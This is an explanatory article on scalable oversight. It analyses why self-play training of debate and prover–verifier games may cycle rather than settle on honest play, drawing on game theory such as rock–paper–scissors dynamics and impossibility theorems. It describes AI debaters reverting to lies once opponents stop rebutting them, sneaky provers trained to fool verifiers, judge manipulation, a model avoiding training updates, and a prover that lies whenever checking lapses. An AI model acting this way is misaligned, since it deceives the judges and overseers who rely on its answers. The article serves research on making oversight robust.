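# Strategy cycling and nonconvergence in self-play training of debate and prover–verifier games

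## Debate and prover–verifier training, and the worry that honesty may oscillate

Debate and prover–verifier games are methods of training AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. They belong to scalable oversight, which seeks to give accurate feedback to systems that can do more than their supervisors. Both methods set AI systems against each other and leave the verdict to a weaker party, which only has to follow the contest. The designers want honest play to win, but their proofs that it does concern the best possible strategies. The strategies that a training run ends with may not be the best ones, and they might have changed again had the run continued.

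### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent gets a reward only for winning. Nobody assigns sides, so both agents may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, a user can take an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

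"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii instead, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The judge sees a single line of argument from a very large tree of possible ones, and that line is good evidence only if each agent would have exploited a weak move by the other.

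The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. Alice states a total and how many of the primes fall in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one half-count must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and the process repeats until the dispute concerns one number, which the judge can test. Alice cannot lose if she told the truth at the start, but if she lied, she loses to any Bob who can find the false half each time. Irving and colleagues show more generally that, with a judge limited to polynomial-time computations, optimal play in debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They offer the result as an analogy and leave it to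 experiment whether human judges are good enough.

### The rules of prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game in which only one party argues. The verifier is weak but trusted, and it earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is stronger but untrusted, and it earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

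One of their test questions was whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The picture is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue cells with one plus in it, three cells wide. The verifier can examine only part of the grid, so it depends on the prover to suggest where to look, though it can ignore the suggestion. The trained prover sends the coordinates of the blue plus if there is one, and otherwise those of the most convincing patch it can find. The verifier looks there and answers correctly in both cases.

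*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. One model plays both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. Both are rewarded for convincing the verifier, the helpful prover with correct solutions and the sneaky prover with incorrect ones. In each round of training, the verifier first learns from a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions by the original model and by the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then learns by reinforcement learning against that verifier's scores. Unlike the 2018 debate game, this version requires an answer key during training, since the rewards depend on which solutions are correct.

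Honesty therefore means slightly different things in the two games. A debater chooses its answer, so its honesty rate is the share of questions on which it gives and defends the answer it has reason to think true. In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover always argues for yes, so the honest outcome depends on the prover and verifier together. It requires that some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes (completeness) and that no prover can trick the verifier into a yes when the answer is no (soundness). Experimenters with either game mostly count correct answers, which are easier to observe than what a model has reason to think.

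### The game theory in brief

Self-play means training a model against copies of itself, or against another model that is learning at the same time. For example, a single model can argue both Alice's part and Bob's, updating its weights after each debate. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. An experimenter can use checkpoints to match the debater from step 10,000 against the debater from step 20,000.

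A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Debate is zero-sum, and so is rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it, so paper is the best response to an opponent that always plays rock. A mixed strategy picks at random among moves with fixed probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors.

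In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. For a zero-sum game, let u(p, q) be the first player's average payoff when it plays p and its opponent plays q. The pair (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium if u(p′, q) ≤ u(p, q) ≤ u(p, q′) for every alternative p′ and q′. The first player's average payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game. In rock–paper–scissors, the only equilibrium is the one where each player plays each move with probability one third, and the value is zero.

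Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that standard, by how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can gain against it. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25 per round. The equal mixture has an exploitability of zero.

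In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will best-respond. If the verifier leads in the picture game, it can commit to answering yes only when it sees a blue plus at the coordinates it receives, and the prover's best response is then to point at the plus whenever one exists. If the prover leads, the verifier will exploit any pattern in the prover's messages that reveals that the answer is no, so the prover does best to commit to messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and in when the players see the problem. A complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium in only three of them. Only the two in which the verifier commits first, before the problem appears, guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound. The researchers nevertheless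 trained their networks on the simultaneous version, which lacks this guarantee, because working out how a follower would respond to each change in the leader often takes a lot of computation.

### The cycle described in 2018

Irving and colleagues wrote that one could hope for stable training if lies are harder to tell than to refute, but whether training would be stable was also among their worries. Even if the Nash equilibria of debate are honest, they wrote, the question remains whether some form of gradient descent can find them. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights in small steps that each improve the current score. Results from self-play in other games gave them hope, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play.

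They then imagined how it might fail. Both agents learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws. Once both are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least lies. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Their scenario ends there, but the return of lying gives the other agent a reason to relearn what it forgot, so the cycle can repeat.

The middle stage is fragile because its debaters are honest but highly exploitable. In equilibrium, debaters tell the truth and can also rebut a lie, but when both sides are honest, only their truthfulness is visible. A test that scores their answers to questions would therefore give these debaters full marks. Whether the payoffs of debate actually drive agents through such a cycle depends on details of the game that the 2018 sketch leaves open.

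Irving and colleagues suggested one remedy, training against a pool of opponents taken from different steps of training, so that an agent keeps meeting liars after its current partner has stopped lying. They said that such a pool can sometimes avoid bad cycles but is neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained with an opponent pool, and its successors did not. Irving and colleagues added that the problem is much the same for debate as for other competitive games, so debate can borrow solutions that researchers find for those games.

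The same paper raises this concern in a passage on security, which considers an agent that tries to manipulate the judge psychologically. People are safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, or if debate works well enough to correct a sudden large defection. If safety comes only from the agents having stayed honest, the system would probably not withstand a large disturbance.

All this was a thought experiment. The paper's one machine experiment could not have shown a cycle, since its debaters did not learn. They argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns to reveal six pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. The experimenters assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, and both chose pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when it saw random pixels and on 88.9% after a debate. This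 is evidence that honesty has the advantage under strong play, at least in this game, but the experiment did not test whether two learners would find such play or keep to it.

Later work has left the gap mostly open. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that self-play had worked well for Go and other games but came without theoretical guarantees. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads both players to the honest protocol from almost any starting point in one toy game, where a prover sees a single bit and tries to make the verifier answer 1. However, the rules forbid the prover from sending the token "1" when the bit is 0, which rules out the most direct lie. They warned that deploying larger systems before training reaches an equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues likewise have no formal guarantee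 of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and aim for an approximate, local one.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that earlier theory analyses the game for a known judge and largely ignores that debate is a training method. Even if a winning strategy for the truth exists, the learner may not be able to find it. In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and receive one verdict per question. They construct cases in which cooperating debaters learn the right answers after a constant number of mistakes but adversarial debaters never can, and this failure does not involve cycling. They also cite two earlier papers, by other groups, whose learning methods bring debaters to equilibrium when the payoffs are fixed. Those results show that play averaged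 over time converges, but they do not establish what the debaters do at the last step.

### Four outcomes, and the test of one checkpoint

Training can converge to honesty. Late checkpoints then behave similarly, produce truthful arguments, and can still refute a lie, so a newly trained opponent gains little against them.

Training can also converge to an equilibrium that is dishonest or uninformative. Anil and colleagues give a simple case in which the verifier ignores the prover. The prover then gains nothing by sending better evidence, and as long as the evidence is worthless, the verifier gains nothing by looking at it. The same could happen in debate if the judge already believes a falsehood and no argument can change that belief, because both debaters would then do best to assert the falsehood. In these cases the learning algorithm has worked correctly, and the problem is in the game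 or the judge.

Under oscillation, training never settles and old strategies return, so the honesty rate rises and falls. Under slow drift, the honesty rate moves in one direction over a long stretch, perhaps because a debater gradually learns what its judge overlooks. Someone who observes training too briefly cannot tell drift from part of a long cycle. The win rate may not help either, because it can stay level while both players keep changing their strategies.

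These differences matter for a proposal by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. Two of their four key claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, and that the error rate will stay within a set bound during deployment, while training continues. They expect models to approach equilibrium given enough time, because training rewards good play, but note that a model could prevent this by avoiding strategies it does not want reinforced. Their expectation is easiest to defend when the opponent is fixed, because what counts as good play changes if the opponent is also learning.

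Even when a game has an honest equilibrium, training may not reach it or stay there, which limits what a person can conclude from testing one checkpoint. Suppose the honesty rate swings between 95% and 50% during a run. A test near a peak would find a mostly honest model, and a test somewhat later would not. If the developer freezes the tested weights, the honesty rate stops swinging, although the model may still be unable to rebut a lie. If training continues, the test result may soon be out of date.

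Oversight games would be most useful on problems without known answers, which is also where choosing a good checkpoint is hardest. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that nobody can then tell which checkpoint is most accurate, so one has to rely on training to converge to something good. The mathematics problems in their runs at Google DeepMind had known answers, which they used only for evaluation. They matched checkpoints of the two debaters against opponents from 5% of training earlier and later, and saw no clear cycling. This is reassuring over short spans, but they never matched a debater from the end of the run against an opponent from the beginning, where a forgotten skill would be most likely to show. They also measured whether final answers were correct, which does not establish that the model was honest.

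## Why learners in zero-sum games can circle an equilibrium

Irving and colleagues imagined a cycle in which a debater returns to lying because its opponent has forgotten how to expose a lie. Learners can also cycle without forgetting. Even if two players each adjust only a single number, and so have nothing to forget, ordinary gradient training can send them around their equilibrium or away from it.

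### The smallest case

Suppose one player chooses a number x, the other chooses a number y, and the first pays the second xy. The first player then minimises f(x, y) = xy and the second maximises it. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. At any other point, at least one player could gain by raising or lowering its number.

The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, their new numbers are

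x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding these gives

x′² + y′² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, unless the players start exactly at zero. With η = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, and after 100 steps the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. They take about 63 steps to go around once, and each lap ends about 37% farther out. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and ends about 3% farther out. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but cannot stop it, because 1 + η² is always greater than 1.

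In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players move on a circle forever. A step of finite size follows the tangent to the circle and so lands outside it, as Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) illustrate in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*.

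The players can also take turns. Suppose the maximiser waits for the minimiser's new number before moving, so that y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays the same from one step to the next. To check this, note that y′ − ηx′ = y and x′ + ηy = x, so

x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ = x′² + y′y = x′² + ηx′y + y² = x′x + y² = x² + y² − ηxy.

For any η below 2, the points that share one value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players stay on that ellipse, so they neither converge to the equilibrium nor escape. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and its farthest point is only about 5% farther from the centre than its nearest. Bailey and colleagues prove that when two players each control many numbers and the step sizes are not too large, alternating gradient steps conserve a similar quantity, and the strategies keep returning close to where they began. They add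 that alternating updates are common in neural network training because they save memory.

The order of the updates determines whether the players spiral outwards or go round in a loop, but neither order brings them to the equilibrium.

### Matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability p and the matcher with probability q, the matcher's average payoff is xy, where x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 both lie between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, so both players show heads half the time. If both favour heads, the mismatcher shifts towards tails and the matcher follows. The mismatcher then shifts back towards heads, and the matcher follows again.

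Rock–paper–scissors works the same way with three moves. A standard rule for learning such games is multiplicative weights. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each move by a factor that depends on how well the move does against the opponent's current mixture, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If v_a is the average payoff of move a, the rule is

new x_a = x_a · exp(ηv_a) / Z,

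where Z is the sum of x_b · exp(ηv_b) over all moves b. For example, suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock then earns 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. A player that starts from the equal mixture and uses η = 1 moves to about 33% rock, 42% paper and 25% scissors. This gives the opponent a reason to play more scissors, which later gives the player a reason to play more rock.

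*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a wider family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player keeps a running total of what each move would have earned, and plays the mixture of moves that maximises the expected total minus a penalty. The penalty is usually smaller when probability is spread over many moves. A penalty based on entropy gives multiplicative weights, and one based on squared probabilities gives a form of gradient ascent.

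Their main theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, where both players use every move with positive probability. Matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors are examples. In continuous time, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property, called recurrence, rules out convergence because a path that keeps returning to its start cannot settle anywhere else. The theorem holds even if the two players use different penalties.

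The proof combines two facts about the differences between the running totals. First, a move's payoff depends on the opponent's mixture and not on the player's own, so a region of starting points keeps its volume as it moves and cannot shrink to a point. Second, the game has a constant of motion, which keeps the paths bounded. In rock–paper–scissors under multiplicative weights, for instance, the product of all six probabilities (three for each player) never changes. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow with constant volume and bounded paths returns almost every point close to its start.

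Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if some moves appear in no equilibrium, the players abandon them and keep cycling among the rest. For example, if rock–paper–scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, both players would learn to avoid it and then circle as before. Under these learning rules, play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that each player always makes the same move.

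### Finite steps lead to the boundary

The recurrence result applies to continuous time, but real training takes finite steps, which push the players outwards, as in the game of xy. The proof for rock–paper–scissors is short. Each move's wins and losses cancel, so a player's three payoffs v_a always add up to zero. One update therefore changes the sum of the logarithms of that player's probabilities by −3 log Z. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z is at least η times the player's current average payoff. The two players' average payoffs cancel, so their two values of log Z add up to zero or more. The product of the six probabilities, which is constant in continuous time, therefore falls at every step unless the players are already at equilibrium.

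James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved the general result in 2018. Bailey and colleagues summarise it as showing that all follow-the-regularized-leader rules move away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games if the players update simultaneously. It holds for any step size, for steps that shrink over time and for players that use different rules. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), multiplicative weights ends up fluctuating erratically near the boundary of the strategy space, where at least one move has almost no probability, even if the equilibrium is fully mixed. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that a randomised version of the rule also moves to the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

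A strategy near the boundary can be far more exploitable than the equal mixture. A player that almost never uses scissors and splits its play evenly between rock and paper loses about 0.5 per round to an opponent that always plays paper. The path is also hard to predict. Bailey and colleagues note that small differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so two runs that start almost alike can soon be at different points of the cycle.

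### Why the average still converges

Many people nevertheless call these learning rules convergent, which is true in the sense that the strategies averaged over the whole run approach equilibrium if both players have low regret. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned per round by playing the best single strategy against the same opponent moves.

To prove this, let p₁, …, p_T and q₁, …, q_T be the two players' strategies over T rounds, with averages p̄ and q̄. Let u(p, q) be the first player's payoff and A that player's average payoff over the T rounds. Suppose the players' regrets are at most ε₁ and ε₂, respectively.

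- The payoff is linear in the opponent's mixture, so a fixed strategy p would have earned u(p, q̄) on average. Low regret for the first player therefore means that u(p, q̄) ≤ A + ε₁ for every p.
- By the same reasoning for the second player, u(p̄, q) ≥ A − ε₂ for every q.
- Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives u(p, q̄) − u(p̄, q) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ for every p and q.

The value of the game lies between the lowest expected payoff that the average strategy p̄ can receive and the highest that any strategy can achieve against the average strategy q̄. The exploitability of each average strategy is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂, the sum of the two players' regrets. If both regrets go to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium play. Bailey and colleagues credit this result to Freund and Schapire (1999), among others.

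The proof uses only the average of the strategies, so it holds even if the strategies never stop moving. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the learners in their recurrence theorem have low regret, with a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponent does. A player could play only rock for the first third of a run, only paper for the second and only scissors for the last. Its average strategy would be an equal mixture of the three, but an opponent who knew which third of the run it was in could beat it every time.

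In the game xy, whether averaging works depends on how the players update. Adding up the minimiser's steps gives x_T = x₀ − η(y₀ + … + y_{T−1}), so the average of y is (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT). With alternating steps, x_T stays bounded and the average goes to zero at a rate of 1/T. With simultaneous steps of fixed size, x_T oscillates with exponentially growing amplitude, and the average does not settle. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a 1/T rate for the alternating method in a broader class of games, where its algorithm also returns the average of all iterates rather than the last one.

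The average in the theorem is an average of policies, which a player can use by picking a round at random and playing that round's strategy. The proof does not cover averaging the weights of neural networks, because a network's behaviour is not linear in its weights.

*The Harder Path* (2026) shows that getting the last strategies to converge can be harder than getting the average strategies to converge. It considers bandit feedback, where a player sees only the payoff of the move it made. The debaters in the model of Lechner and colleagues are in a similar position, since they receive one verdict per question. After T rounds, the error of the average strategies can shrink as fast as T^(−1/2). For the last strategies, no algorithm in which the players learn separately can guarantee better than T^(−1/4) under the stricter measures of error that the paper considers. Ignoring constants, reducing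 the error to a tenth takes about 100 rounds at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower one. One reason is that when the opponent is close to equilibrium, a player's good moves all have nearly the same payoff, so the player learns little from each round about which is better.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, the oldest rule in this literature, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far and plays the best response to those frequencies. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, trace it to 1951 papers by George Brown and Julia Robinson and describe it as the first of many rules that converge in zero-sum games. Robinson proved that the frequencies of play approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but this does not imply that the moves themselves settle.

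In rock–paper–scissors, players can keep cycling through the moves while the frequencies of those moves approach equilibrium. Suppose both players open with rock and then change moves only if another move is strictly better against the opponent's record. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on. After the first 31 rounds, each has played rock 10 times, paper 15 times and scissors 6 times. Scissors, the best response to that record, would earn 5/31, or about 0.16, per round. By the end of a later streak, after 631 rounds, the best response would earn about 0.03 per round. The streaks keep getting longer, but each is a smaller share of the history than the one before, so the frequencies approach one third each.

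At every moment, however, each player is making a single predictable move, and an opponent could win every round by knowing that move in advance. The players' results against each other don't show this, because every round is a tie.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that even the frequencies may fail to converge in games that are not zero-sum. In a game like his, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers are equal, and the second earns 1 if its number is the next one up (with 1 following 3). Otherwise both earn nothing. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. If both start with 1 and use fictitious play with the same rule for ties, the pair of moves changes after streaks of 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Each later streak is roughly 1.5 times as long as the one before. The frequencies keep swinging because every new streak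 makes up about a third of all play so far.

Debate with a fixed judge is zero-sum, so the guarantees for average play apply to it, at least in an idealised form. In prover–verifier games, the two sides' interests sometimes align, and those guarantees no longer follow. Low regret still brings the record of joint play to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have gained by committing in advance to a single move. This is a weak standard, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues point to games in which such an equilibrium consists entirely of strictly dominated moves, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

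### Strict equilibria attract learners and mixed ones do not

In some games, the players' last strategies do converge to equilibrium. Suppose two players each name the number 1 or 2, the player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, and equal numbers tie. Naming 2 is always better, and multiplicative weights quickly learns to do so. This equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who deviates from it alone does worse. At the equilibrium of rock–paper–scissors, in contrast, all three moves earn the same, so a player who drifts away from the equal mixture loses nothing immediately.

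Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under follow-the-regularized-leader learning in continuous time. A learner that starts close to an asymptotically stable equilibrium stays close and eventually converges to it. The result covers the whole family of learning rules and games with any number of players, whether or not they are zero-sum. The proof begins with the same conservation of volume that underlies recurrence. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are stable under many of these rules, so stability and strictness coincide in all but exceptional games.

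Every strict equilibrium is pure, but a pure equilibrium is not strict if a player has another reply that does just as well. Flokas and colleagues also consider learners that settle into a repeating pattern instead of a point. For multiplicative weights and similar rules, any pattern that attracts nearby learners must include at least one state in which every player plays a pure strategy.

*Survival of the strictest* (2021) studies the same family with discrete steps and inexact information, including bandit feedback. With suitably small steps, an equilibrium of a generic game is stable in the corresponding probabilistic sense if and only if it is strict, so mixed equilibria remain unstable under noise.

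These results are local. Learners that start near a strict equilibrium converge to it, but the theorems do not specify how near they must start. A game may also have several strict equilibria, including bad ones. Whether honest play is a strict equilibrium depends on the payoffs of the particular oversight game.

A learner can also stay near a mixed equilibrium without converging to it, as players do on the circle around x = y = 0. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) links this weaker kind of stability to whether some other outcome would make all players better off. In its two-by-two examples, the learners move away from the equilibrium when such an outcome exists and stay nearby when none does. In a zero-sum game, no outcome can be better for both players than another, which is consistent with the closed orbits of matching pennies.

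### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that under a modest restriction on what players know, no learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The restriction is that the rule must be uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Multiplicative weights, gradient steps and fictitious play are all uncoupled.

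One of their examples has three players with two moves each. Player 1 scores by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 by choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 by choosing differently from player 1. The only equilibrium has everyone choosing each move half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can shift the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses one move 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. If the learning rules converge, player 1 must stop adjusting at this new equilibrium. But player 1's rule takes no account of player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%. Player 1's own rule therefore doesn't pull it back to 50%. The same holds for the other two players, so small deviations from the equilibrium cannot all die out.

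The theorem therefore excludes any smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule in continuous time that responds only to current strategies and reliably converges in every game close to this one. It does not exclude convergence in narrower classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell name two-player zero-sum games as an exception, because a player who knows its own payoffs in such a game also knows its opponent's. A follow-up paper, *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), studies rules that involve chance, and Milionis and colleagues report that one of these, which uses random search, converges to approximate equilibria.

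Extra memory can also help learners converge. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) let each player keep additional internal variables, which it can use, for instance, to predict where payoffs are heading. They show that for any finite game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium that meets a regularity condition, some such uncoupled rule converges from nearby starting points. But they also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both, so a designer may be able to find a rule that works for a given game but not one that works for every game.

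Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that even players with full knowledge of the game cannot always converge if their learning rule is deterministic and continuous and leaves them at rest at every equilibrium. The proof uses a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole in it and the space of all strategies does not, so no such rule can lead every starting point to the loop. The paper uses a demanding definition of convergence, in which some measure of progress must fall steadily until play reaches an equilibrium and must have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

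The theorem's proof uses a degenerate game, meaning one that depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost no games are degenerate. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges by computing an equilibrium and moving straight towards it. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria in a range of nondegenerate games, but only for rules that leave players at rest at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rules that involve chance.

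A rule that moves players straight to an equilibrium is hardly learning, since someone has to find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for all games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this is the real obstacle. They conjecture that if players could efficiently compute each step of a rule that converges in every game, then an efficient method for finding equilibria would exist, even if the rule took an enormous number of steps. They have confirmed this for two families of rules and give reasons to think that standard proof techniques will not settle the general case.

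None of these theorems rules out convergence of the last strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. Efficient methods for computing an equilibrium of such games have long existed, and Milionis and colleagues list several learning rules that provably reach one, including optimistic and extragradient methods. Whether players circle in these games depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. For example, plain gradient steps fail to converge even when the payoff is xy.

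## When honesty would cycle: the payoffs of oversight games

The judge's verdicts determine the payoffs in an oversight game, so whether learners settle on honesty, circle around it or drift away from it depends largely on which strategies beat which in front of that judge. The three small games below illustrate this with invented numbers, and they treat a whole way of debating, such as telling the truth and rebutting any lie, as a single move.

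Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, support a similar simplification. They split debate into an answering phase, where both debaters choose answers at the same time, and an argument phase, where they take turns. For any question and pair of answers, the value of the argument phase is the first debater's average payoff if both argue as well as possible. The choice of answers then reduces to a table with one value for each pair. If the designers also randomise who speaks first, neither debater has an advantage. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium strategy leads to an accurate answer.

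### Truth beats every lie

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and truth beats each available lie in 70% of debates. Truth then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 against a lie and 0 against itself. A debater who switches to lying against a truthful opponent goes from 0 to −0.4, so truth against truth is a strict equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium, because truth averages more than zero against any opponent who sometimes lies, and in a symmetric zero-sum game no strategy can average more than zero against an equilibrium strategy.

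It does not matter how the lies do against each other. Lie A might beat lie B 90% of the time, which is better than truth does against B, and learners would still end up honest. To see this, let t₁ and t₂ be the probabilities with which the two debaters tell the truth. Under multiplicative weights in continuous time, log t₁ grows at a rate equal to what truth would earn against the second debater, minus what the first debater earns on average. The same goes for log t₂. When the two rates are added, the debaters' average earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

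d/dt log(t₁t₂) = 0.4(1 − t₁) + 0.4(1 − t₂).

The right-hand side is positive whenever either debater sometimes lies. So if both debaters sometimes tell the truth at the start, the product t₁t₂ rises until both always tell the truth.

With a single lie and a step size of 0.1, the odds of truth against the lie grow by about 4% per round, and a debater goes from telling the truth 1% of the time to 99% in about 230 rounds. If the judge were so weak that truth won only 51% of debates, the debater would still learn to be honest, but the same change would take about 4,600 rounds.

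### A judge whose verdicts form a loop

Now suppose that truth beats lie A 70% of the time, lie A beats lie B 60% of the time, and lie B beats truth 60% of the time. Lie B might sound natural to the judge, and lie A might be a more elaborate lie that happens to expose B. The winning margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

Let t, a and b be the equilibrium probabilities of truth, lie A and lie B. Each move must earn the same amount against this mixture, and that amount is zero because the game is symmetric:

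- truth: 0.4a − 0.2b = 0
- lie A: 0.2b − 0.4t = 0
- lie B: 0.2t − 0.2a = 0

The third equation gives t = a and the first gives b = 2a, so at equilibrium debaters tell the truth 25% of the time and lie 75% of the time (25% lie A and 50% lie B).

A simple test of the judge could miss this. Truth has the best overall record, winning 55% of debates against a lie picked at random, while lie B wins 50% and lie A 45% against their two rivals. But learners move towards whichever lie is winning rather than picking one at random.

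Ordinary learning algorithms cycle in this game, as they do in rock–paper–scissors. When most debaters tell the truth, lie B does best. When most use lie B, lie A does best, and when most use lie A, truth does best again. If one model plays both sides and starts out telling the truth 80% of the time and using each lie 10% of the time, then under multiplicative weights in continuous time its honesty rate swings between about 81% and 0.5%, and averages 25% over each cycle.

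The average-policy theorem guarantees that the mixture of all these strategies approaches equilibrium, but this game's only equilibrium is mostly dishonest. An algorithm whose last strategy converged would end up at the same mixture. Fixing the oscillation would therefore replace an honesty rate that sometimes reaches 81% with one that stays at 25%.

Making the truth more persuasive against one lie can even reduce its share of the equilibrium. If truth beat lie A 90% of the time instead of 70%, its share would fall from 25% to about 17%, because lie A beats lie B, and a weaker A leaves more room for B. If truth still beat A 70% of the time, its share would rise only to a third as B's advantage over truth shrank to nothing. Once truth wins even slightly more than half of its debates against B, it beats every lie, and the equilibrium jumps to complete honesty. How often real judges produce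 such loops is an empirical question.

### Lying and checking

The first game treated telling the truth and rebutting lies as one skill. In the cycle that Irving and colleagues imagined, debaters keep telling the truth but lose the ability to rebut lies, so a model of that cycle has to separate the two skills. In the game below, a prover chooses whether to lie, and a checker simultaneously chooses whether to check. Each cell gives the prover's payoff and then the checker's.

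| | Check | No check |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lie** | −4, −0.2 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the prover is honest, the checker saves 0.2 by not checking. The prover then gains by lying, the checker gains by checking again, and the prover goes back to honesty.

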